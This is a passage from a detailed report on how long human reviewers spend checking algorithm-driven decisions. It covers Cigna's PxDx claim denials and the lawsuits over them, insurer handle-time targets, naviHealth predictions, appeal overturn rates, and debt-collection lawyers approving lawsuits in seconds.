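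Still, the two rates together show how little a company learns from appeals when hardly anyone appeals. Suppose patients appealed 5 percent of the 300,000 denials and won 80 percent of those appeals. Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, or 4 percent of the total. An executive could then say that 96 percent of the denials had stood, although Cigna had reversed four out of five of those it reviewed on appeal. The other 285,000 would not have been reviewed again.

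### The lawsuits

Some people at Cigna had doubts about PxDx from the start. A former executive who helped conceive it told ProPublica that "it might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the legal department had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would have difficulty complying with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not investigated the facts.

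In July 2023 Suzanne Kisting-Leung and another plaintiff sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, lists six named plaintiffs, who wanted to represent everyone in the same position. Under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, they claimed that Cigna owed them the benefits it had denied and had breached its fiduciary duty to run a health plan in its members' interest. They also claimed that Cigna had violated California's law against unfair competition.

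The complaint also alleges an average of 1.2 seconds, but it relies on ProPublica's article for the number. The many news stories about the lawsuit don't provide a second source either.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss the case and denied the rest (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claim for benefits for all six plaintiffs. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), they had not identified the terms in their health plans that entitled them to payment. He allowed them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to. He also removed three plaintiffs from the case entirely, including Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, because Cigna said that PxDx had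 not evaluated their claims.

The other three, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, could continue with the fiduciary duty claim. Dababneh and Abbas could also continue under California law.

The fiduciary claim depended on who made the decision, because the plan required a medical director to determine whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its medical directors used PxDx. Drozd wrote that the plan's wording did not mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he called Cigna's reading an abuse of discretion.

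Under this reasoning, review time matters only as evidence of whether the doctor or the software made the decision. A medical director who waited a minute before pushing the button would have the same problem if the software had decided, and a fast decision could comply if the doctor really made it.

When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have described a plausible legal claim, not whether it is true. Drozd therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button, and Cigna can still prove that they reviewed the claims. Cigna's lawyers also read the ruling as partly favorable, because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that prohibited a system like PxDx.

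Abbas dropped out of the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Dababneh and Rentsch remain as the named plaintiffs, and only Dababneh now has a claim under California law. In the complaint, Rentsch mentions a June 2016 letter from Cigna about an epidural injection, but Cigna denies sending it to him.

A second lawsuit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, makes similar allegations. It began in Connecticut on 2 November 2023 (Law360, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al*, 2023). In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss it as the product of a "misleading" news article. The lawyers in the two cases have agreed to coordinate so that each Cigna witness has to testify only once.

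According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An official company representative had testified in April, followed by other Cigna witnesses, and the parties had scheduled a second representative's testimony for 13 to 15 October.

The same filing proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to request class certification, the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs made the request on 30 October and put the class at 3 million members. The court has not ruled on that number. It is not outlandish, since Cigna's doctors would sign 3 million denials in 20 months at their early 2022 pace, although some patients would receive more than one. The proposed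 schedule gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond.

No testimony about how long the doctors took appears to be public yet. Cigna's lawyers wrote in 2025 that the evidence would show the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. To show that, they would need the times for individual batches and a record of what each doctor opened before signing. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

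## Time targets for insurance doctors who open each case

Insurance doctors also decide requests for care that patients haven't had yet, and for these they are supposed to open the file. An insurer can limit the time for this work without announcing a limit. It records how many minutes each type of decision takes on average, credits every doctor with that many minutes per case, and compares the total credit with the hours the doctor worked. The industry calls the minutes recorded or allowed per case *handle time*. A doctor who takes longer than the handle time appears to be working less.

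### Debby Day's productivity score

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong examined the January and February 2022 editions of a monthly dashboard, a spreadsheet that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors. The handle time was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its medical directors took, but Day and others said they were the maximum.

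The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters looked for a formula that fitted:

> score = (cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ time worked

The reporters' formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but didn't say what was wrong with either. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to match the scores that closely.

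In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent, slightly below the median, and warned that it could fire her if she failed. Suppose she spent 160 hours in a month deciding only prior authorizations, with no meetings or training, and the 2022 handle time of four minutes applied. She would need 2,400 decisions to score 100 percent and 1,680 to score 70 percent, or one every 5.7 minutes. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 5.7 minutes is enough to read a 1,200-word file once and think about it for 40 seconds. In four minutes she could read only about 950 words.

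The score depends on how fast a doctor reviews cases as well as how much time the doctor spends on them. Cigna said it measured how doctors divided their time between medical judgment and other work, such as meetings, but that is roughly true only for a doctor who works at the average speed. A doctor who spends eight minutes on each four-minute case and never attends a meeting scores 50 percent, the same as a colleague who takes four minutes and sits in meetings half the day. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the doctor read slowly or did other work. Some doctors also scored above 100 percent, which is impossible for a share of time.

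An average used as a time target can also fall once managers enforce it. If one doctor takes three minutes and another takes five, the average is four. If a manager gets the slower doctor down to four, the average falls to three and a half, and that doctor is too slow again. It is unclear whether Cigna ever recalculated its handle times this way.

Day's boss wrote to her in February 2019 that transaction volume was one of the factors "we use to determine merit raises", bonuses and stock awards. Cigna told the reporters that doctors' pay did not depend on denials or handle time. Both statements could be true because volume and handle time are different measures, but if the reporters' formula is right, the dashboard calculated volume by multiplying the number of cases by their handle times.

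### Why the prepared answer is quicker

Day thought the time pressure produced denials. The nurse who recommended a denial had already written the wording for it, so the doctor only had to paste it in. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard the term and would not tolerate the behavior. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would do better to approve everything, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and possibly a phone call to the patient's doctor.

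Cigna's argument is reasonable for a doctor who starts each case from scratch. Day didn't, because most of the work on a denial was done before the file reached her, and disagreeing with the nurse meant doing new work. A time target favors whichever answer is already prepared. If software prepared approvals instead, the same four-minute target would push doctors toward approving.

Day told Rucker and Armstrong about mistakes she had caught in files from Cigna's nurses in the Philippines. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound, although the patient had injured a hip. In an appeal over a test, the file listed a sexually transmitted disease, but Day worked out that the patient had toenail fungus. A doctor can find mistakes like these only by comparing the nurse's summary with the original record.

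These examples don't show how common such mistakes were. Day wanted to know how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell her. In a call she recorded, her supervisor said "nobody's asking you not to do quality work" and "we need to get your productivity up".

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expected thorough and independent reviews. It said it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors, but later added that managers might discuss the figure with a "significant outlier". Day was hardly an outlier in early 2022, when a third of her peers scored lower in January and a quarter did in February. There is good evidence that Cigna pressed her to work faster, including emails, the recording and the accounts of two other former medical directors whom the reporters found independently. The evidence that the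 pressure led to wrong denials is weaker and comes mostly from the doctors' own accounts.

### Faster reviews and more denials at UnitedHealthcare

Software can shorten a review even when no one sets a time target. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes two tools that a UnitedHealthcare committee considered in the spring of 2021. The staff had more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

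Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization pointed the doctor or nurse to the important evidence in a file. According to the committee's minutes, it was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and the reviewer still had to verify the evidence. In internal tests, it saved an average of six to ten minutes per review. UnitedHealthcare's reviews without it must therefore have averaged more than six minutes, longer than Cigna's four. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Cigna's doctors got files that a nurse had already prepared.

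The other tool, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", came from UnitedHealthcare's Healthcare Economics department. It approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to a review team. The minutes record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The recorded explanation for the increase was "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning the first reviewer had overlooked evidence against the treatment.

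Perhaps the reviews got better. Software can find a test result on page 40 that a tired nurse missed, which would save time and justify a denial. Even fair software that reversed approvals and denials at the same rate would raise the denial rate, because UnitedHealthcare approved more than nine in ten requests. If the software found decisive new evidence to reverse 1 percent of approvals and 1 percent of denials, a denial rate of 8 percent would rise to about 8.8 percent.

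The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations worries that reviewers were under pressure to follow the algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer who sees a flagged reason to deny a request, and has less time for the file, may not look for evidence for approving it. Skitka found this automation bias in students using a computer aid. According to UnitedHealthcare's minutes, the company had "validated" the higher denial rate, but somebody would have to read the rest of the file, as well as check that the flagged evidence exists, to know whether a denial was right.

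The sorting may also account for some of the change. Suppose 8 of 100 requests deserve a denial and the software approves 60 of the others by itself. The reviewers then deny 8 of the remaining 40, so their denial rate rises from 8 to 20 percent even though every patient gets the same answer as before. The average handle time over all 100 requests also falls, because no one spends time on 60 of them. Sorting can't be the whole explanation if the minutes are accurate about the missed evidence, because some individual decisions must then have changed.

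A fairly simple test could have shown UnitedHealthcare whether the new denials came from better detection of mistakes or from pressure on doctors. The company could have given a random sample of the changed cases, mixed with unchanged ones, to doctors who saw neither the first decision nor the software's output. If those doctors mostly agreed with the new denials, the model was finding real mistakes.

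The committee tentatively approved the model in May 2021. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care, which patients receive in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after they leave the hospital, in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022, so there is no sign that the two tools caused a general surge in denials.

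Automatic approval also raises the average time that the remaining cases need, because software approves the easy requests first. In January 2019, CVS expected 16 percent more requests for procedures that year in the division that covered its Medicare Advantage members, and planned to cut the clinical team that reviewed them from 242 people to 220. That is 28 percent more requests per person, which lowers the ceiling on time per request by 22 percent unless software takes over some of the work. CVS was developing software to do that, but even if it kept the minutes per reviewed case the same, reviewers would have less time than the harder cases need.

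### How naviHealth's predictions steered staff

In 2021, UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute care for Medicare Advantage patients to naviHealth, a company its parent had bought the year before. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes a 2019 case in which a naviHealth document projected a 16.6-day stay for a patient in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

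The prediction also came early in the process, which adds to the evidence because one case could be a coincidence. A January 2022 presentation describes a naviHealth care coordinator running nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes or for whom.

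The strongest claim about steering comes from the news outlet STAT. According to the subcommittee staff's summary of its reporting, UnitedHealthcare set performance goals for reviewers that included strictly following the algorithm's recommendations. The staff's own documents don't prove this, and the staff concede that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in computer code or official messages.

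Unlike a four-minute handle time, a goal like that doesn't limit how long a review takes. A coordinator could spend a whole afternoon on one patient and still miss the goal by letting the patient stay two days longer than predicted. Review times therefore wouldn't reveal the pressure to follow the prediction. Comparing each patient's predicted stay with the day coverage ended would be more useful. If the two match far more often than the algorithm's accuracy can explain, the staff are probably following the prediction.

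Saving reviewers' time is also worth little in this part of insurance. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials of such requests at $2.5 billion, or roughly $11,000 each, compared with about $135 for the nerve test on Cigna's PxDx list. At $11,000 per denial, an insurer can easily afford an hour of a doctor's time, so the cost of that time is not a good reason to keep reviews short.

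UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge of them. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the increase, but the cause could be the algorithm, stricter managers, a stricter reading of the coverage rules, or some combination.

### What reversed denials can show

If reviewers were denying care that patients were entitled to, appeals should reveal some of the mistakes. In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests from June 2024. The first, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers 19 companies with about 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. The summary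 reports that the companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent, according to a letter that two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent the company in July.

As at Cigna, these reversals cover only the few denials that somebody appealed. Out of 1,000 requests, the companies denied 120. About 22 of these denials led to an appeal, and the companies reversed about 21, or 17 percent of all denials. If patients had appealed the other 98, the companies might have reversed none of them or all of them, so the share of denials that couldn't survive an appeal is somewhere between 17 and 99 percent.

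An earlier audit suggests that appealed denials can differ widely from denials overall. In 2022, HHS OIG examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed in 2022. The years differ, and the audit covered all kinds of care, so the 13 percent can't be applied directly to nursing facilities, where wrongful denials were more common. Still, the gap is a reason not to read 95 percent as the share of denials that were wrong.

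Even a correct estimate of wrong denials wouldn't show that the reviews were rushed. The doctor may have read the file for half an hour and applied too strict a rule. An insurer also has its own reasons to reverse a denial. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and reversals there affect the plan's public star rating, according to a Humana training presentation. UnitedHealthcare's 99.7 percent reversal rate is so high that the company may have reversed denials almost automatically, in which case the reversals are weak evidence about individual files.

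Overturn rates also vary by type of care. Insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals, according to the hospital association AHA, citing the second HHS OIG study. These lower rates do not prove that the first reviews were more careful. UnitedHealthcare denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied 41 percent on average, and HHS OIG found it "unclear why" some companies denied so much more than others.

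Companies can also lower their overturn rate without improving most of their reviews. In emails from December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases patients were likely to appeal. One aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process". If reviewers took more care only with the cases the software flagged, the company would lose fewer appeals, but patients who never appeal would be no better off. The emails don't show that UnitedHealthcare built such a system.

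HHS OIG concluded only that the overturn rate "indicates that some enrollees were initially denied medically necessary care", as quoted in the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. To connect such denials with review time, an auditor would need a random sample of all denials, the time the reviewer spent on each, and a fresh decision by a doctor who knew neither the original decision nor how long it took. Insurers that track handle times already have the review times.

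### How many doctors the work needs

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate investigators that software could only approve requests and that a human reviewer had to make any final denial for medical reasons. In a letter published in October 2025, Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), asked UnitedHealthcare whether this was still its policy. The July 2026 letter repeated the question. CMS said in 2024 that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that the insurer must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS later proposed further limits on insurers' use of AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

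The insurers' assurance is about who decides, so it would be true even if a doctor signed after two seconds. The July letter also asks how many employees and contractors review UnitedHealthcare's post-acute requests, how many of them are doctors, and how many requests and denials there were each year. Anyone could use those numbers to calculate the ceiling on review time.

The request counts and denial rates in *Refusal of Recovery* imply that UnitedHealthcare denied about 74,500 requests for post-acute care in 2022. If a full-time doctor works 1,800 hours a year, reviewing those denials would take 41 doctors at an hour per denial, 14 at twenty minutes, and three at Cigna's four minutes. The insurer would need somewhat more doctors than this, because they also review requests that they approve.

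The same calculation works for WISeR, where only refusals need a clinician's review. Dividing the clinicians' working hours by the number of refusals gives the maximum average review time per refusal at each company.

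## Seconds per file in lending and debt collection

Ralph Gulko, a lawyer at the New Jersey debt collection firm Pressler & Pressler, stated in an affidavit that he had Daniel Bock's file open for four seconds on 20 October 2011. He then approved a lawsuit against Bock over an unpaid credit card. Judge Kevin McNulty's opinion in *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014) describes the firm's process in unusual detail. The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts, whereas insurers usually dispute outsiders' figures for their doctors' review times.

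### From a data file to a signed lawsuit

Bock had run up a debt on a MasterCard from HSBC Bank Nevada. Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts from lenders, acquired his and hired Pressler to collect $8,021.57. Midland sent the firm an electronic record with Bock's name, address and Social Security number, the balance, the interest rate and the dates of recent payments. The record then went through several checks, none of them by a lawyer:

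1. Pressler's staff checked that no required information was missing.
2. An outside vendor's software checked whether the debtor was dead or bankrupt, had a verifiable address, or already had a claim against him in Pressler's system.
3. Pressler's own software repeated much of this and looked for signs that the debtor had paid or hired a lawyer.
4. The firm sent a form letter and waited 35 days for a reply.
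5. An "Approve for Suit Department" checked whether the legal deadline for suing had passed, whether there was an open dispute, and whether the client had set any restrictions.
6. A "Summons and Complaint" team checked the address and the deadline again, then generated the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, by filling in a standard form.

Gulko was the only lawyer in the process. One of his two monitors showed the draft complaint, and the other showed a summary of the debtor's data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If the two matched and he saw no warning, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint to the department that filed it with the court. The firm admitted that he looked at nothing else unless something seemed unusual or incomplete.

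Comparing the two screens was a weak check, however long it took, because Pressler had filled in the complaint from the same data that appeared in the summary. If Midland had sent the wrong balance, both screens would have shown it. Gulko could still catch a fault in the form-filling or act on a warning someone else had left. Cigna's doctors were in a similar position if they only compared two codes that the software had already compared.

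### What the log adds to the daily count

Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. He testified that he usually reviewed 300 to 400 a day and had sometimes reached 1,000. If he did nothing else for eight hours, the time ceilings are:

| Complaints in a day | Longest average review time |
|---|---|
| 300 | 96 seconds |
| 400 | 72 seconds |
| 673 | 43 seconds |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds |

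The text that McNulty quotes from Bock's one-page complaint is about 70 words long, which an average reader finishes in 17 or 18 seconds, well within these ceilings. Gulko could have read 673 complaints of that length in one working day with hours to spare, so the daily count doesn't show that he skipped the reading.

The log for Bock's file shows that Gulko reviewed it for four seconds. An average reader gets through 16 words in that time. Even at 800 words a minute, the laboratory limit, Gulko would have read only 53 words. The First Circuit had no log of review time in the Albathani deportation case.

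Gulko had seen the same form thousands of times and hardly needed to reread the standard wording, so he had to check only the names, account number, dates and amounts. Four seconds may be just enough to match a name, a creditor and a balance across two screens, which is roughly what McNulty assumed Gulko had done. Four seconds seems too short to compare a sixteen-digit account number as well.

The lawyer spent four seconds on one file, Bock's, although the figure is often reported as an average. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, wrote that he spent "an average of four seconds" on a complaint. At that average, he would have finished all 673 in about 45 minutes. The opinion doesn't give the times for the other 672 files, so his review of Bock's may have been unusually quick.

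The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against Pressler in 2016. It found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. These times fit the ceilings in the table and suggest that four seconds was at the short end.

Gulko rejected 10 of 673 complaints that day, an override rate of 1.5 percent. He could have rejected all ten because a warning had appeared on the second screen, in which case the earlier checks found the problems and he only acted on them. Judging how much his own review contributed would require knowing how many of the ten already had a warning and how many complaints with a warning he approved.

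### The firm's defence and the court's answer

Bock sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors to use "false, deceptive, or misleading" representations. One example the law gives is falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts had already applied this to collection letters that carried a lawyer's name although no lawyer had looked at the debtor's case. Bock argued that a lawsuit signed by a lawyer gives the same impression more strongly.

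Pressler answered that consumer debt cases are simple and that forms and computers were good enough for them. The firm also pointed out that nothing in the complaint had turned out to be false. It said debt collection is competitive and called its standardized method its "secret sauce".

McNulty had no objection to the computers or to the staff without law degrees. The law, he wrote, "does not mandate drudgery". What he held to be misleading was the signature, because it told Bock that a lawyer had taken a meaningful part in the case. Whether Bock owed the money was a separate question. Under McNulty's test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has done two things by the time of signing:

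- drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it;
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim.

A four-second review failed both parts of the test. It failed the second because McNulty thought no inquiry of any kind could fit into that time. He also had other evidence on the second part. Nobody at Pressler had looked at Bock's card agreement or at the contract that was supposed to have transferred his debt to Midland, and the firm's software had not checked them either. Yet Pressler claimed in the first sentence of the complaint that Midland now owned the account.

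Gulko would therefore have failed the test even if he had studied his two screens for ten minutes, because neither showed the documents that could have confirmed or refuted the claim. A minimum review time would have slowed the firm down without giving its lawyer any more information.

A debt case can be simple if the amount, the debtor and the owner of the debt are certain. Pressler checked for dead or bankrupt debtors, bad addresses and missed deadlines, but it took Midland's word for who owned the debt, which weakens much of the argument that these cases were simple. Bock replied to the lawsuit that he was not aware of the bill and asked for evidence of it.

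McNulty wrote that Gulko's four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had learned in some other way what the card agreement said or how the debt had changed hands. A lawyer could presumably read a bank's standard agreement once and rely on it in thousands of cases. It is harder to know in advance who owns a particular account, because debt buyers purchase accounts in bulk and somebody has to confirm that the account was in the batch.

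Pressler also wanted credit for its staff's work. McNulty refused, relying partly on *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz*, a 2009 decision by a federal judge in New York. In that case another law firm had reviewed the debt before passing it on, and the judge held that even a lawyer's earlier review could not replace an independent review by the lawyer who signed. Applied to insurance, this rule would mean that a nurse's twenty minutes with a file don't count as the doctor's review. But the rule is about lawyers in debt cases, and doctors may well divide their work differently.

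The *Miller* lawyers weren't especially rushed by Gulko's standards. Two partners signed 211 collection letters in one day, which would have allowed over four minutes per letter if both had spent eight hours on nothing else. They lost mainly because they had not looked at the store's card agreement or its file on the customer. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer did look at the data for nearly every account, but for perhaps a few seconds each. A federal appeals court said that the brevity of his review "lays bare its cursory nature". None of these decisions set a minimum number of seconds, and an earlier appeals court ruling in *Miller* expressly declined to do so.

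### Whether a borrower who owes the money has been harmed

In May 2016, while Pressler's appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court decided *Spokeo v. Robins*, which said that a person cannot sue in federal court over a procedural violation that did no concrete harm. This mattered because Bock had settled Midland's lawsuit for $3,000 and didn't deny that he owed the debt. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2016), a panel of the Third Circuit appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Marjorie Rendell, sent the case back to McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered concrete harm. The panel did not rule on the four-second review.

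Pressler argued that Bock had not been harmed. The firm said it had sued the right man in the right court for the right amount, and that Bock had his own lawyer when he settled. If Gulko's review was poor, the firm said, the only possible victim was the client, who may not have received the legal work it paid for.

McNulty disagreed in his second opinion in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017). He held that debtors have a legal right to truthful information about whether a lawyer has reviewed the case, even though they have no right to the review itself. A debtor who believes that a lawyer has examined the claim and found it sound may hire a lawyer in response, or may accept a bad settlement if they can't afford one. McNulty restored his original judgment and the damages of $1,000, the most the law allowed without proof of a loss.

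A firm could instead tell the debtor that nobody has reviewed the case. Pressler had tried this in its first letter to Bock, which said on the firm's letterhead that no lawyer had "personally reviewed the particular circumstances" of his account. Bock did not sue over that letter, but McNulty compared such disclaimers to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". He doubted that they work, since the Third Circuit had already given no effect to one on the back of a similar letter.

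Because the appeals court didn't address the question, the four-second ruling remains the view of one district judge. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted in 2017 that the question of what counts as meaningful involvement by a lawyer remained unanswered. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer law, had supported Bock in the appeal, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard". That is probably right, but it gives little guidance on whether a two-minute review would be enough.

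### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

In its complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2014), the CFPB alleged that the Georgia debt collection firm had filed more than 350,000 lawsuits in the state from 2009 through 2013. The firm had hundreds of staff but only 8 to 16 lawyers at any time. According to the complaint, one lawyer signed about 138,000 lawsuits in 2009 and 2010, or about 1,300 a week.

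According to the complaint, staff decided whom to sue, drafted the papers and put them in mail buckets for the lawyers. The lawyers checked grammar and spelling, and the firm expected them to spend no more than a minute on each suit.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia refused the firm's request to dismiss the case and estimated the most time its lawyer could have spent on each lawsuit. The court assumed that the lawyer did nothing but sign lawsuits for eight hours a day, five days a week, without vacation, and concluded that the lawyer had "less than a minute" for each. That is wrong, because forty hours is 144,000 seconds, which allows 111 seconds for each of 1,300 lawsuits a week. The lawyer would have needed to sign more than 2,400 a week to bring the maximum below a minute.

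The mistake probably made no difference to the ruling, because at this stage the court had to accept the CFPB's allegations as true, including the separate allegation about the one-minute expectation. But the corrected ceiling weakens the argument based on volume. If Hanna's complaints were as short as Bock's, the lawyer had time to read each one several times.

The volume is damaging only if the lawyer also had to look at the evidence. If the contract, the transfer of the debt and the payment history come to 2,000 words, an average reader needs 504 seconds to read them, so a lawyer averaging 111 seconds per case could have read them in at most 22 percent of cases. The CFPB alleged that the firm sued without investigating whether the facts were true, and that many debt buyers could not produce the original contracts.

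The firm had other lawyers but gave 85 percent of the signing to one person, which accounts for much of the shortage of time. It filed about 162,000 lawsuits in 2009 and 2010. If eight lawyers had shared them equally, and each had worked 1,800 hours a year on nothing else, they would have had more than ten minutes per lawsuit. Sixteen lawyers would have had 21 minutes. The real figures would have been lower because the lawyers also had other work, such as going to court.

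Volume therefore has to be reported per reviewer. In a similar complaint against the New York firm Forster & Garbus, the CFPB (2019) alleged that a "small roster" of lawyers had filed over 99,000 collection lawsuits from 2014 through 2016. The busiest year was 2014, with about 45,600 suits. One full-time lawyer could have spent 142 seconds on each suit that year, while ten could have spent almost 24 minutes. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many lawyers there were and what other duties they had.

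Courts have also dismissed complaints that relied only on a lawyer's large caseload. McNulty mentions *Richardson v. Midland Funding*, a 2013 Maryland case about a lawyer who was counsel of record in some 11,668 other collection cases. The judge dismissed it because the borrower had not alleged enough about what the lawyer did or how the firm reviewed its cases. The CFPB had investigated Hanna before suing and could describe both.

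Hanna's lawyers objected that no rule sets how much involvement is enough, so the firm could not have known that it was breaking the law. The court agreed that there was no specific standard and said that the involvement required depends on the facts of each case. But it thought any lawyer would understand that skimming a complaint for typing errors is different from examining the client's claim.

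### Lawsuits that the firm dropped

Most of Hanna's lawsuits ended in a settlement, or in a default judgment because the borrower did not appear. The CFPB said the firm routinely dropped cases when borrowers responded. It dropped more than 40,000 lawsuits after serving them, about one in nine of the total. Borrowers with a lawyer were almost four times as likely to have their case dropped.

The CFPB believed that the firm often dropped these cases because it couldn't substantiate its claims. That is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if the debts were valid but too small to justify a contested hearing. Contested cases, like appeals against insurance denials, are also a poor sample of the rest, since borrowers who hire a lawyer may have better defences. They do show that the firm had little reason to spend time on evidence before suing, because it seldom had to produce any.

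The CFPB announced a settlement on 28 December 2015, and it became final on 6 January 2016, according to Venable's *Law Firm Settles CFPB Lawsuit on Debt Collection* (2016). American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm $3.1M for Robo-Lawsuits* reported that the firm had to pay $3.1 million. The figures on signatures and minutes were never tested at trial and remain allegations, although the number of lawsuits would be easy to check in court records.

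Pressler and two of its partners agreed to a CFPB order a few months later and paid a penalty of $1 million. New Century Financial Services, a debt buyer that used the firm, paid $1.5 million. The order also requires Pressler to keep an electronic record showing that it follows proper procedures. A record of which documents a lawyer opened would be far more informative than the length of the review, because the main problem with Gulko's review was the material he never saw.

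By May 2017, collection lawyers had changed their policies and practices because of the two settlements, according to the trade publication insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*. The article has no figures for how long they spent on each case after the changes.

### The same records for loan approvals

The lawyers in these cases signed after the borrower had stopped paying. A loan officer signs off on a credit model's recommendation before the loan is made, and the lender's software can record the same things: when the officer opened the application and decided it, which documents the officer opened, what the model recommended, and whether the officer followed it. In the European Union, these records can also help show whether the officer or the model made the decision, because the EU's highest court has ruled, in a case about the credit scoring company SCHUFA,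 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Lending has one advantage over insurance for studying overrides, because researchers can eventually tell whether some of them were right. If the model recommends a refusal and the officer lends anyway, the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid.

Suppose an officer approves 20 applicants whom the model recommended refusing, and the model predicted that a quarter of them would default. If only two default, the officer may have noticed something the model didn't account for. But an officer who picked the 20 at random would also see two or fewer defaults about 9 percent of the time. If only 20 of 200 such loans defaulted, such a low default rate would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

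The opposite kind of override, in which an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, is harder to judge because there is no loan and therefore no repayment record. An officer who refuses many good borrowers could look careful because the remaining loans are safe. To measure that mistake, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the refused applications and see how many borrowers repaid.

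## How long doctors look at medical images when AI has read them first

In breast cancer screening, radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, can eventually learn about both their false alarms and the cancers they missed. Further tests clear healthy women who were called back, and a missed cancer may turn up before the patient's next screening, which lets researchers re-examine the old scan. Lenders, by contrast, rarely find out anything about the borrowers they refused. Screening programs can also record review time, which radiologists call reading time, for hundreds of thousands of scans.

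### Where AI enters the reading

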